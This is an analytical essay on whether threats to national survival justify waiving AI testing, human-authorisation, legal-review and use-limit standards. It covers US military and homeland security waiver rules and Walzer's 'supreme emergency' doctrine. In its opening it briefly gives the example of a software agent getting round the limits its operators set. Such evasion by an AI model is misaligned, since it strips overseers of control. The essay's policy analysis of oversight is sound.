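# Does survival justify lower standards? National security exceptions to AI safety and ethical rules

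## What does the survival argument say, and which standards would it lower?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told the Pentagon's senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence comes from the artificial intelligence strategy of the Department of War (2026), the name that the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025. Alignment is a term from AI research for how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A targeting aid that marks ambulances as troop carriers has an alignment problem, and so does a software agent that gets round the limits its operators set. In plain words, Hegseth wants the armed forces to accept AI systems that do not yet behave quite as they should, because he thinks that waiting for better ones is more dangerous. (He does not define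 the word, and in office English "alignment" can also mean agreement among departments. The technical sense is the natural one in a memorandum about AI, though.)

His sentence is a short version of the survival argument, the claim that a threat to a state's existence or security justifies lower safety, verification or ethical standards for its AI systems. Such systems are already in use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the war with Iran. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the department's general AI service, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier.

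### The five premises

Hegseth's version leaves most of its steps unstated. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The state faces a grave threat.
2. AI bears on whether the state meets that threat.
3. The standard in question costs time or capability.
4. That cost exceeds the harm that the standard prevents.
5. The state can confine the exception to the emergency.

If all five hold, the state may lower the standard while the emergency lasts, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them fails.

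A defender of the survival argument can offer some support for each of its claims. The White House's June 2026 presidential memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, accuses rivals of deploying autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Decoder cites Georgetown University researchers who reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found trials of AI for unmanned combat vehicles and for finding targets. As evidence that AI makes a difference, a defender can point to a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Meeting the standards can also take too long. Commercial models improve so fast that a long test campaign may end by approving a model its maker has already replaced, and soldiers may die for lack of a defence still waiting to be tested. A state can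 at least try to limit an exception by tying it to one system, one theatre and one official who can withdraw it.

The fourth premise is a comparison, and a little notation shows what goes into it. Let *L* be the loss if the threat comes true, *d* the amount by which keeping the standard raises the chance of that loss, and *h* the expected harm that the standard prevents over the same period. The standard costs more than it saves when

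*d* × *L* > *h*.

People who invoke survival talk mostly about *L*, but *d* matters just as much. Suppose a war would kill a million people, and three months of testing raise the chance of those deaths by one in a million. The expected loss from testing is then one life, so a test that prevents two accidental deaths is worth keeping even though the possible loss is catastrophic. If the delay raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected loss is a thousand lives and the same test should be dropped. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't estimate either *d* or *h*. The value of *d* can also be negative, if an untested system fails in battle and makes defeat more likely.

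(The whole comparison assumes that the harm is the sort of thing one may weigh. Some people hold that certain rules are not open to weighing, and Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", a danger so close and so terrible that it may override the rules of war, is an attempt to say when even those give way.)

Each premise can fail on its own. Staff use GenAI.mil for routine office tasks as well as military planning, and someone can believe that the country is in mortal danger but doubt that drafting travel forms faster will save it. Sometimes the standard isn't what causes the delay. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memorandum on drone defences that tells the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless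 a material change creates a new risk. This saves weeks without lowering the standard, because the delay came from doing the same review twice. Someone can also accept the whole calculation for this month and still refuse the exception because nobody can say when it will end.

Conversely, an official may see no grave threat and still think that approvals take too long. This is an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy, which the White House memorandum also makes. It can be argued without appealing to survival, and such an appeal should not be used to give it more weight.

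### How grave a threat?

"Threat" can refer to at least three situations. A state's existence may be threatened by conquest or the destruction of its population. It may face a serious military threat from an enemy that could kill its soldiers, take territory or wreck its bases, even though the state would survive a defeat. Or it may be in a rivalry in which another country competes with it for the military and economic lead over decades, with no attack under way.

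Ukraine has plausibly faced a threat to its existence since the Russian invasion. Drone attacks on American bases abroad are a serious military threat. In the January strategy, Hegseth describes a rivalry. He calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and asks officials to judge risks "as if we were at war", so the strategy does not depend on a war. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, used survival language for the same rivalry in September 2026. He told Politico that AI is a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's Hungarian-language article *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* uses the phrase "potentially existential capability", which applies "existential" to the technology rather than the danger.

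So officials often make the argument about a threat to existence but apply it to a rivalry, which weakens more than the first premise. In a rivalry, a month's delay rarely decides anything, so *d* is small for any single test. A race "for the foreseeable future" also has no end date that could limit an exception. The defender's best reply is that a rivalry can turn into a war at short notice, and a state that only starts building then will be too late. That is true, and it is a good reason to build early, but it is a much weaker reason to skip testing, because the state has time to test in the years before a war.

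### The four kinds of standard

The standards that the argument would lower are of four kinds, and they protect against different things. The main American rule for weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), contains the first three: system verification, human judgment over force, and legal review. Limits on permitted uses come mostly from elsewhere. (In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. What follows describes the 2023 text.)

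**System verification** means testing and analysing a system to show whether it does what it should and nothing it should not. US documents call it "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Under the directive, developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. This duty continues after the initial operational tests. If a contractor changes an armed drone's software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work and identify any new states the system can enter, so that faults are found before a unit flies the drone.

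There is some evidence that practice is already patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, although their teams were the best placed to know. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines came in a nonbinding memo.

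The White House memorandum of June keeps the duty to test but orders faster adoption, and observers disagree about which matters more. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution.

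**Human authorisation of force** means that a person decides whether a weapon strikes. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without that decision, and "on the loop" if it can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without an operator.

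In a case from the same article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it must be decided whether the swarm should hunt for single tanks nearby that may or may not belong to the formation. An operator in the loop would look again and be responsible for the decision. Without an operator, the decision depends on twenty-minute-old information, and it becomes unclear which commander is responsible for a mistake.

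The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately flexible. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, obtained by Bloomberg, which states that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply is compatible with the doctrine's statement about the future, since the official was speaking about the present.

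**Legal review** is a lawyers' examination of a weapon before the state buys or fields it. For weapons that go through senior approval, the directive requires a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Under the current drone-defence memorandum, lawyers should generally finish reviewing drone-defence weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That deadline is tight but still requires a review, and ten days may be plenty for a jammer much like one they have already reviewed. If the state dropped the review, an unlawful weapon would still be unlawful, but the state would find out later, when the design is hard to change and someone may already be dead.

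**Limits on permitted uses** rule out certain purposes even for a system that works perfectly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Trump administration then shut the company out of government systems. Testing can't replace such limits, because a program that searches every citizen's messages is more dangerous to citizens when it is accurate. The White House memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that ban goes no further than existing law and authority. If a use is lawful only because no legislature foresaw it, a separate limit may be the only thing preventing it.

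These standards also constrain a military in different ways. Testing and legal review delay fielding, human authorisation takes seconds in combat, and a limit on use removes a capability permanently. The survival argument therefore has to succeed separately for each standard. If a hundred drones attack a base at once, the defenders may have no time to approve every shot. That is a strong case for letting the guns fire under supervision, but not for reading the mail of people at home.

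### How a standard gives way

"Exception" is the general word for the several ways a government can depart from a standard. An *exemption* is written into the rule itself and leaves out a class of systems or users, so nobody has to plead an emergency or sign anything. The directive, for instance, does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines.

A *waiver* is a named official's decision to set aside a rule in a particular case. Under the directive, new autonomous weapons outside certain defensive categories need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this requirement "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts that clause among the directive's significant loopholes. However, the clause covers only the senior approvals, and the separate section on testing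 remains in force.

Officials can also change a rule's content while keeping its name, without having to waive anything. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that AI should be "equitable", meaning that staff would work to reduce unintended bias. In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth announced that the days of equitable AI were gone, and that "responsible AI" would from then on mean truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

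A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The White House memorandum has a similar limit. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can make exceptions for up to one year and must report them in writing within 30 days. The directive's waiver for urgent military need has no expiration date.

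## Which safety rules for state AI can be waived, and by whom?

The executive branch wrote most of the American rules on military AI for itself, as presidential orders and department policies. An official who can issue such a rule can usually let someone waive it, and the terms for waivers vary considerably between documents.

Five documents show the range of answers. Two have come up already, the January 2026 strategy that Hegseth issued for the Department of War and the Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), binds the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Hegseth signed the memorandum on drone defences on 28 September, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. On the civilian side,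 MeriTalk reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), revised its Directive 139-08 on AI in September.

| Document | Standard it touches | Who may set it aside | Ground | Duration | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior approval of new autonomous weapons | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No end date | Not specified |
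| January 2026 strategy | Any Pentagon requirement that is not in a statute | Barrier Removal Board | Not specified | No end date in the unclassified text | Not specified in the unclassified text |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Testing and reliability of national security AI | No waiver of the testing duty; agency heads write the detailed rules | None | Annual review of the rules | White House officials review the testing methods |
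| Drone-defence memorandum (September 2026) | Full approval before use | The approving official, by interim approval | Tests point to low or manageable risk | Interim or time-limited | A joint task force hears of refusals |
| DHS Directive 139-08 (September 2026) | Any requirement of the directive, including its bans | Chief AI officer | Technical and operational reasons, in writing | No end date | Relevant DHS officials |

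Only the weapons directive requires urgency for a waiver. The Barrier Removal Board and the DHS officer can waive a rule because it is slowing a project down, even when there is no grave threat of the kind the survival argument depends on.

### The Barrier Removal Board

In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers", including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, and the security approvals that software needs before running on a military network. The under secretary for research and engineering is to convene a monthly Barrier Removal Board, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" and to pass other obstacles up for immediate decision.

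The Board cannot waive a statutory requirement, which is one that Congress has put into law. Most of the standards that proponents of the survival argument would lower are not statutory. The weapons directive and the five ethical principles of 2020 are both department policy.

The unclassified text doesn't specify what an applicant must show, when a waiver ends, or whether anyone outside the department is told. The strategy also has a classified annex, which may add conditions. Suppose a program office has a target-recognition tool that passed its laboratory tests but hasn't undergone the trials in dust and rain that its service normally requires. The office could ask the Board to waive those trials, and nothing in the published strategy would require it to show that a war is near or to run the trials later. A careful Board would insist on both, but whether the Board is careful depends on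 its members.

Hegseth also changed how officials should use their discretion when no rule needs waiving. His instruction to decide "as if we were at war" applies to risk tradeoffs and "other subjective questions". Testing raises many of these questions, including whether forty trials are enough and whether one unexplained failure deserves another month of investigation. A test director who decides them as she would in wartime will probably stop testing sooner, and because this requires no waiver, an auditor will have none to review.

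The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. This limits the time for testing, though it doesn't cancel any test. Thirty days is plenty to run automated checks, which the department can write in advance, on a new version of a familiar model. It's probably too short to learn how tired analysts behave when the new model makes new kinds of errors. So the deadline's effect depends on how much testing the department has prepared before a release. Hegseth's choice of measures doesn't encourage that preparation. The Chief Digital and AI Office must report "deployment velocity" every month and rank projects by speed and impact, with no matching count of errors or accidents.

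The drone-defence memorandum uses deadlines too, and puts most of the paperwork on officials who refuse requests. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. If an approving official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. Under a similar rule in the January strategy, an office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal.

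There is a decent reason to make officials defend their refusals. A base commander who waits two months for permission to use a jammer has in effect been refused, without anyone having to take responsibility. But officials who have to defend every refusal, and seldom an approval, will approve more requests, including some they should have refused.

On interim approvals, the drone-defence memorandum is more careful than the January strategy. An official may let operators use a system while the longer paperwork continues, but only if testing points to low or manageable risk. The shortcut therefore depends on a test result, and the approval can carry an end date. The Pentagon's release, as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memorandum authorises no violation of law and no compromise of public or service members' safety. (These are the September terms. Hegseth reissued the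 document in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports.)

The Pentagon has also written new safeguards this year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that classes AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules are sensible, and they show that a department can add safeguards even when it is in a hurry. But they are department policy, so on a plain reading the Board could waive them.

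### The review of autonomous weapons

The importance of the waiver of senior approvals in Directive 3000.09 depends on how often the Deputy Secretary uses it, and there is little public evidence about that. In 2019, when the policy was seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Breaking Defense offers two explanations. Either no proposed lethal weapon had been autonomous enough to need the review, or every weapon that needed it had received a waiver, in which case the exception had replaced the rule. The first is quite plausible. A drone like the Altius, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target, would probably not need the review, and that gives manufacturers a reason to keep the operator in the design. But the 2019 statement doesn't show which explanation is right,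 and it doesn't cover the drones of the last few years.

The January strategy makes it less clear who decides. The directive reserves its waiver for the Deputy Secretary and requires urgent military need, but the Board may waive non-statutory requirements generally, including the directive's. A lawyer would normally say that the more specific clause governs, so a program office could not avoid the Deputy Secretary by going to the Board. The strategy doesn't say so, however. Until Hegseth settles the point, which he could easily do, an office in a hurry has an argument for trying the Board first.

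NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, a period that ended on 3 September 2026. No updated text appears to be public, but one may exist, because the Pentagon doesn't always announce such changes. It approved its new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, and according to NDTV the only public edition is still the one from 2018.

The doctrine also suggests what an update might do. It describes current practice as a human starting each action, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. If the new directive accepted monitoring as enough in more situations, some weapons that now need senior approval might no longer need it, which would make the waiver less important.

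Nguyen and Horowitz assess the June memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, sees the update as common sense because the technology has changed a great deal and a clearer text would help the public, which now reads a document meant for officials. But he says everything depends on the update's substance, which was unknown when he wrote.

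After this update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review could add tests for failures that nobody knew about in 2023. It also gives officials who find a requirement tiresome a yearly chance to remove it permanently without claiming urgent need.

### What NSPM-11 changed

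The memorandum's four policy pillars include adoption, adaptation and accountability. *Adoption* means finding missions where AI helps, removing unnecessary barriers and giving staff the most advanced models "without delay". *Adaptation* means fitting commercial and open-source systems from several suppliers to government use. *Accountability* means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for civil liberties.

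The *assurance* pillar protects system verification. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one holds up under varied conditions, including some outside its intended range. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A drone that recognises tanks in clear weather is reliable in those conditions, but it isn't robust if smoke makes it mistake other things for tanks, and it isn't controllable if its operator can't call it back.

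Under the memorandum, testing, evaluation, validation and verification "shall be implemented", with no provision for waiving that duty. (Its one-year exceptions concern contracts with AI companies.) On paper, this is stronger than anything in the January strategy. Hegseth's Board can waive department requirements, but it has no obvious power to waive a presidential order. However, the memorandum doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Agencies decide that when they write the detailed rules, and the Board's power to waive the department's rules still gives it wide discretion over testing.

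The memorandum also rescinded NSM-25, the Biden administration's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Nguyen writes that under the Biden approach, a civilian standards body ran voluntary tests of the most advanced models. The new memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts.

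Civil liberties groups are worried about the loss of a framework that accompanied NSM-25. It prohibited certain uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", and EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no such framework.

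If a written rule bans a use of AI, an officer who wants it has to get the ban lifted or obtain an exception, and either step leaves a record. If her only instruction is to follow the law, she can ask a lawyer whether the use is legal and, if it is, go ahead without a waiver.

EPIC wrote four days after the signing. The memorandum does order some kind of replacement. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy must be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, the budget office's memorandum on AI in the rest of government, but only "to the extent appropriate". A policy that named banned uses would address much of EPIC's complaint. A classified annex was due the same day, but outsiders couldn't check whether officials followed a binding ban that appeared only there.

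EPIC also objects that the accountability pillar mentions the privacy and civil liberties only of American "citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum can't take those rights away, but an analyst who uses it to decide whose rights need protecting could wrongly conclude that a permanent resident isn't covered.

### Do speed and assurance go together?

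The White House denies that it has lowered any standard. In its memorandum, it promises to streamline purchasing and deployment "while maintaining rigorous oversight". If it can do both, the survival argument is partly unnecessary, because the state would not have to sacrifice safety for speed.

Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the best case for this view. He calls speed and safeguards "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He argues that the government did not build the leading models and can neither copy them nor easily do without them. It therefore has to find ways to trust systems whose makers it doesn't control, by testing them before deployment, monitoring them in use and being able to cut them off when something goes wrong.

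The drone-defence memorandum fits this view because it bans repeat safety reviews and requires services that face the same threat to reuse each other's test results and paperwork. NSPM-11 orders common testing methods, which could make such reuse possible for AI generally. But this can only save time if somebody has done the first test properly, in a setting close enough to the new one. For example, a model that sorts maintenance reports well at an air base may not sort intelligence reports well in a war.

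Much therefore depends on who does this work and with what money, and NSPM-11 is vague about both. It gives the duty to assure AI systems to "the national security enterprise", which means every agency. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the director of the National Security Agency lead the joint strategy on risk management, three more departments coordinate, and four White House officials review the result. The new AI test range is "subject to the availability of appropriations". By contrast, each favoured project in Hegseth's January strategy has a single accountable leader, must give a first demonstration within six months and reports every month.

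It would be unfair to make too much of this, because several agencies have to agree on any common standard, a president cannot appropriate money, and presidential orders routinely include the caveat about appropriations. The memorandum also named who would write the testing methods and gave them 120 days to submit them. But it gives no official both the duty to ensure that the tests take place and the power to stop a system that fails. Nguyen seems to recognise part of the problem, since he wants Congress to write the assurance mechanisms into law and to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation, which suggests that the money is not already there.

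The Pentagon has a division that helps staff apply its responsible-AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office found that the department had authorised ten positions there in 2023, had filled three by February 2026, and was unlikely to fill the rest. The office also surveyed ten AI projects, KJZZ reports, and four of the ten project officials said their system's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. None of the four needed a waiver, because the guidelines are not binding.

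Analysts disagree about how far the June memorandum breaks with the past. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both administrations put responsibility on human commanders. They focus on different parts of the policy. Responsibility for a bad strike is much the same under both memorandums, but the June one makes a real change by removing the framework of banned and high-impact uses. Horowitz worries about trust, because an accountability rule works only if the people who enforce it respect outside checks, and he doubts that this White House will persuade others that it does.

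### The waiver at Homeland Security

The broadest waiver is in a civilian department, DHS, where Directive 139-08 now lets the chief AI officer set aside "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses". The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. MeriTalk notes that the clause does not authorise exceptions to law, regulation or government-wide policy, so the officer could not use it to waive M-25-21.

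The remaining limits are ones DHS chose for itself. One of them forbids staff to rely solely on an AI output for an arrest, a search, a civil penalty or a denial of government benefits. The chief AI officer can waive this rule. Suppose a program flags a man as a likely fraudster and an employee wants to stop his benefits on that basis alone. With a waiver, the employee could do so unless the law separately requires a human to examine the evidence.

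FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* collects objections to the waivers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complains that a waiver can last indefinitely, that DHS need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that the department's own privacy and civil rights staff have no independent check on it. The "relevant officials" with whom the chief AI officer coordinates might include a privacy officer, but they need not. Bowman's specific complaints are stronger than his general claim that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", which is too sweeping because plenty of workable rules allow exceptions. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent officer to be able to write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

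The same officer may also approve AI uses and order the retirement of those that violate the directive. Even a conscientious officer who has approved a project will find it hard to see its flaws, and so is badly placed to judge whether it deserves an exception.

FedScoop links the waiver to a $125 million contract that ICE awarded in September for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potential criminals before they act. The directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring, and ICE has promised to check any AI used under the contract against it. FedScoop's account doesn't suggest that DHS has granted a waiver. But ICE's promise depends on the directive, which one official can suspend.

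DHS also lowered some standards by rewording them. The chief privacy officer used to have to ensure that AI did not erode privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that AI complies with them. A tool that links records nobody could link before may erode people's privacy while complying with every written rule. Human oversight used to be mandatory for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. It is now mandatory for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. A risk score that is one of six factors in a decision may no longer require oversight, even if it changes the outcome.

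### What Congress could put out of reach

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a rule that had been moved from policy into law. Senator Mark Kelly has tried to make this change for human control of weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that he added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A panel's vote does not make law, and a statute can contain its own waiver, but Congress would then choose the grounds for the waiver, its time limit and who must be told.

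The Pentagon is planning a new organisation that may want waiver powers. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters by October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memorandum of 30 November that schedules talks with Congress on the command's purchasing powers by the end of the year. According to the memorandum, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come.

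Hegseth can delegate to the new commander only the powers he has himself, so a statute would still bind the command. Those powers might include some over department policy, in which case an officer whose job is to field drones quickly might also decide which of the department's own checks to skip. Horowitz mentions the further concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound even by the rules that Congress sets.

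## Can a threat to survival justify breaking a moral or legal rule?

Most of the American waivers don't require an official to show that anyone is in danger. Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers and lawyers were arguing about what a government may do when it can show that the danger is as bad as it claims. They usually argued about the deliberate killing of civilians, which is a harder case than skipped tests.

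### Walzer's two tests

The best-known answer comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he starts from the position that civilians have a right not to be attacked, even when the side with the just cause is losing. A government may override that right only in a "supreme emergency", a term he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A government could not justify bombing enemy cities to prevent the imminent loss of a border province, because that loss is not terrible enough. Nor could it do so to stop a hostile state that might build a terrible weapon in twenty years, because that danger is not imminent.

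Walzer doesn't think the threat of defeat is enough by itself to create a supreme emergency, because defeat can mean anything from heavy reparations or a loss of face for the leaders to the murder of millions. He doesn't mark the exact point at which such an emergency begins, but he puts Nazism well beyond it. He also thinks, "not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to a single nation can be enough if the enemy means to enslave or exterminate it. Even then, the government may not attack the innocent while it has other means of fighting and winning.

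His example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. The bombers couldn't aim at anything much smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. From November 1940, commanders told crews to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they had ruled out aiming at docks and factories. Over the war, the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

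Walzer defends the bombing of German cities up to the summer of 1942 as a wager. The leader commits a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, to try to prevent an evil too large to measure. Walzer asks readers to suppose that Germany's defeat would have been much less likely without the bombing, but he admits that he doesn't know the real odds. Even if the war is won, the killing may have been unnecessary, because victory might have come without it. In Walzer's view, the leader must study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives.

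By July 1942, Churchill acknowledged that the Russian fighting and the American entry into the war had created other ways to win. Walzer thinks the excuse no longer applied by then. The raids continued for almost three more years, during which most of their German civilian victims died. Defenders of the later raids argued that bombing would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument because the raids were no longer meant to avert a catastrophe, only to win sooner and with fewer losses. Anyone who defends an exception for AI because it saves time is making this later argument rather than the one from 1940.

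In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer called his position "the utilitarianism of extremity" (quoted in Tanaka 2006). Rights determine what a state may do in normal times, and consequences determine it when a community's deepest values are in danger, but the limits "never disappear". On this view, a leader who bombs a city to save the country does what a leader should do and also commits a crime.

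The historical case is weaker than Walzer's argument requires. Bellamy points out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Britain did not stand alone in 1940, since it had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and that bombing cities was not its only option. Walzer concedes the second point by calling his example a "fantasy", though a morally important one. If even Britain in 1940 passes the tests only when some of the facts are imagined, few governments will pass them in real circumstances.

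### Why only states, and do the numbers matter?

C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, asks why only states should have this excuse. Walzer treats the early city bombing as terrorism and still defends it, but he condemns terrorism by groups that have no state. In a chapter of Meggle (2005), *Ethics of Terrorism & Counter-Terrorism*, Coady writes that only a powerful argument could reserve the excuse for states, and that Walzer's argument fails. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, discusses a longer paper by Coady and points out that Walzer applies a double standard about evidence, because he is lenient with state leaders who can't be sure that an atrocity will work but not with other groups.

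Walzer's answer depends on the value of political communities, whose members inherit a way of life and pass it on to their children. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the doctrine on this basis and calls it "tightly cabined". But a people without a state can be such a community, and if someone is about to massacre it, its claim is as strong as any government's. A better reply is to let any political community plead supreme emergency if it meets the same tests, which hardly any will. A movement fighting for independence would not qualify merely because bombs were its only weapon.

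That reply addresses the charge of favouritism but not Coady's practical worry. Governments at war judge their own emergencies, so they tend to stretch the excuse, as Britain did after 1942, and their enemies then copy them. Dissent reports his complaint that the idea is "too elastic" because it depends on subjective views of what counts as an emergency. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* also considers whether one's enemies could use the excuse. Coady and Bertram would both deny it to everyone. Coady's worry is stronger for AI, because a government can skip a software test without anyone outside noticing, whereas it can't bomb a city in secret.

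Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, uses an imaginary case to explain Daniel Statman's objection about the number of deaths. A large aggressor is about to exterminate a small, decent country, which can save itself only with weapons that will kill more innocent people than they save. Walzer's doctrine seems to let the small country use them. But if killing innocent people is justified because it prevents a greater evil, that justification appears to fail here, because more innocent people die.

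Statman therefore looks for a justification in self-defence, which doesn't depend much on numbers. A man may kill ten people who are all trying to murder him. But a street cleaner or a child in the aggressor's capital isn't trying to murder anyone, so self-defence gives no right to kill them. Statman concludes that the exception has no moral basis.

Benbaji tries to defend Walzer by changing how outcomes are compared. He judges an outcome partly by how far people's rights are violated and how much contempt the violations express. The Nazis killed because they denied that their victims had any rights as human beings, and Benbaji counts such killing as far worse than killing done with regret to prevent it. On this view, the small country may defend itself even if doing so causes terrible harm. The view also explains why the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya,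 since deaths caused by an asteroid express no contempt for the victims.

Benbaji's reply makes the exception depend on what the enemy believes about its victims, so it might not apply against a conqueror who kills for land or oil and has no theory about his victims' worth. Benbaji acknowledges a further difficulty, which he leaves for another paper: if killing many innocent people can be right to prevent a vast evil, killing a few should be right to prevent a small one, and then the exception is no longer confined to emergencies.

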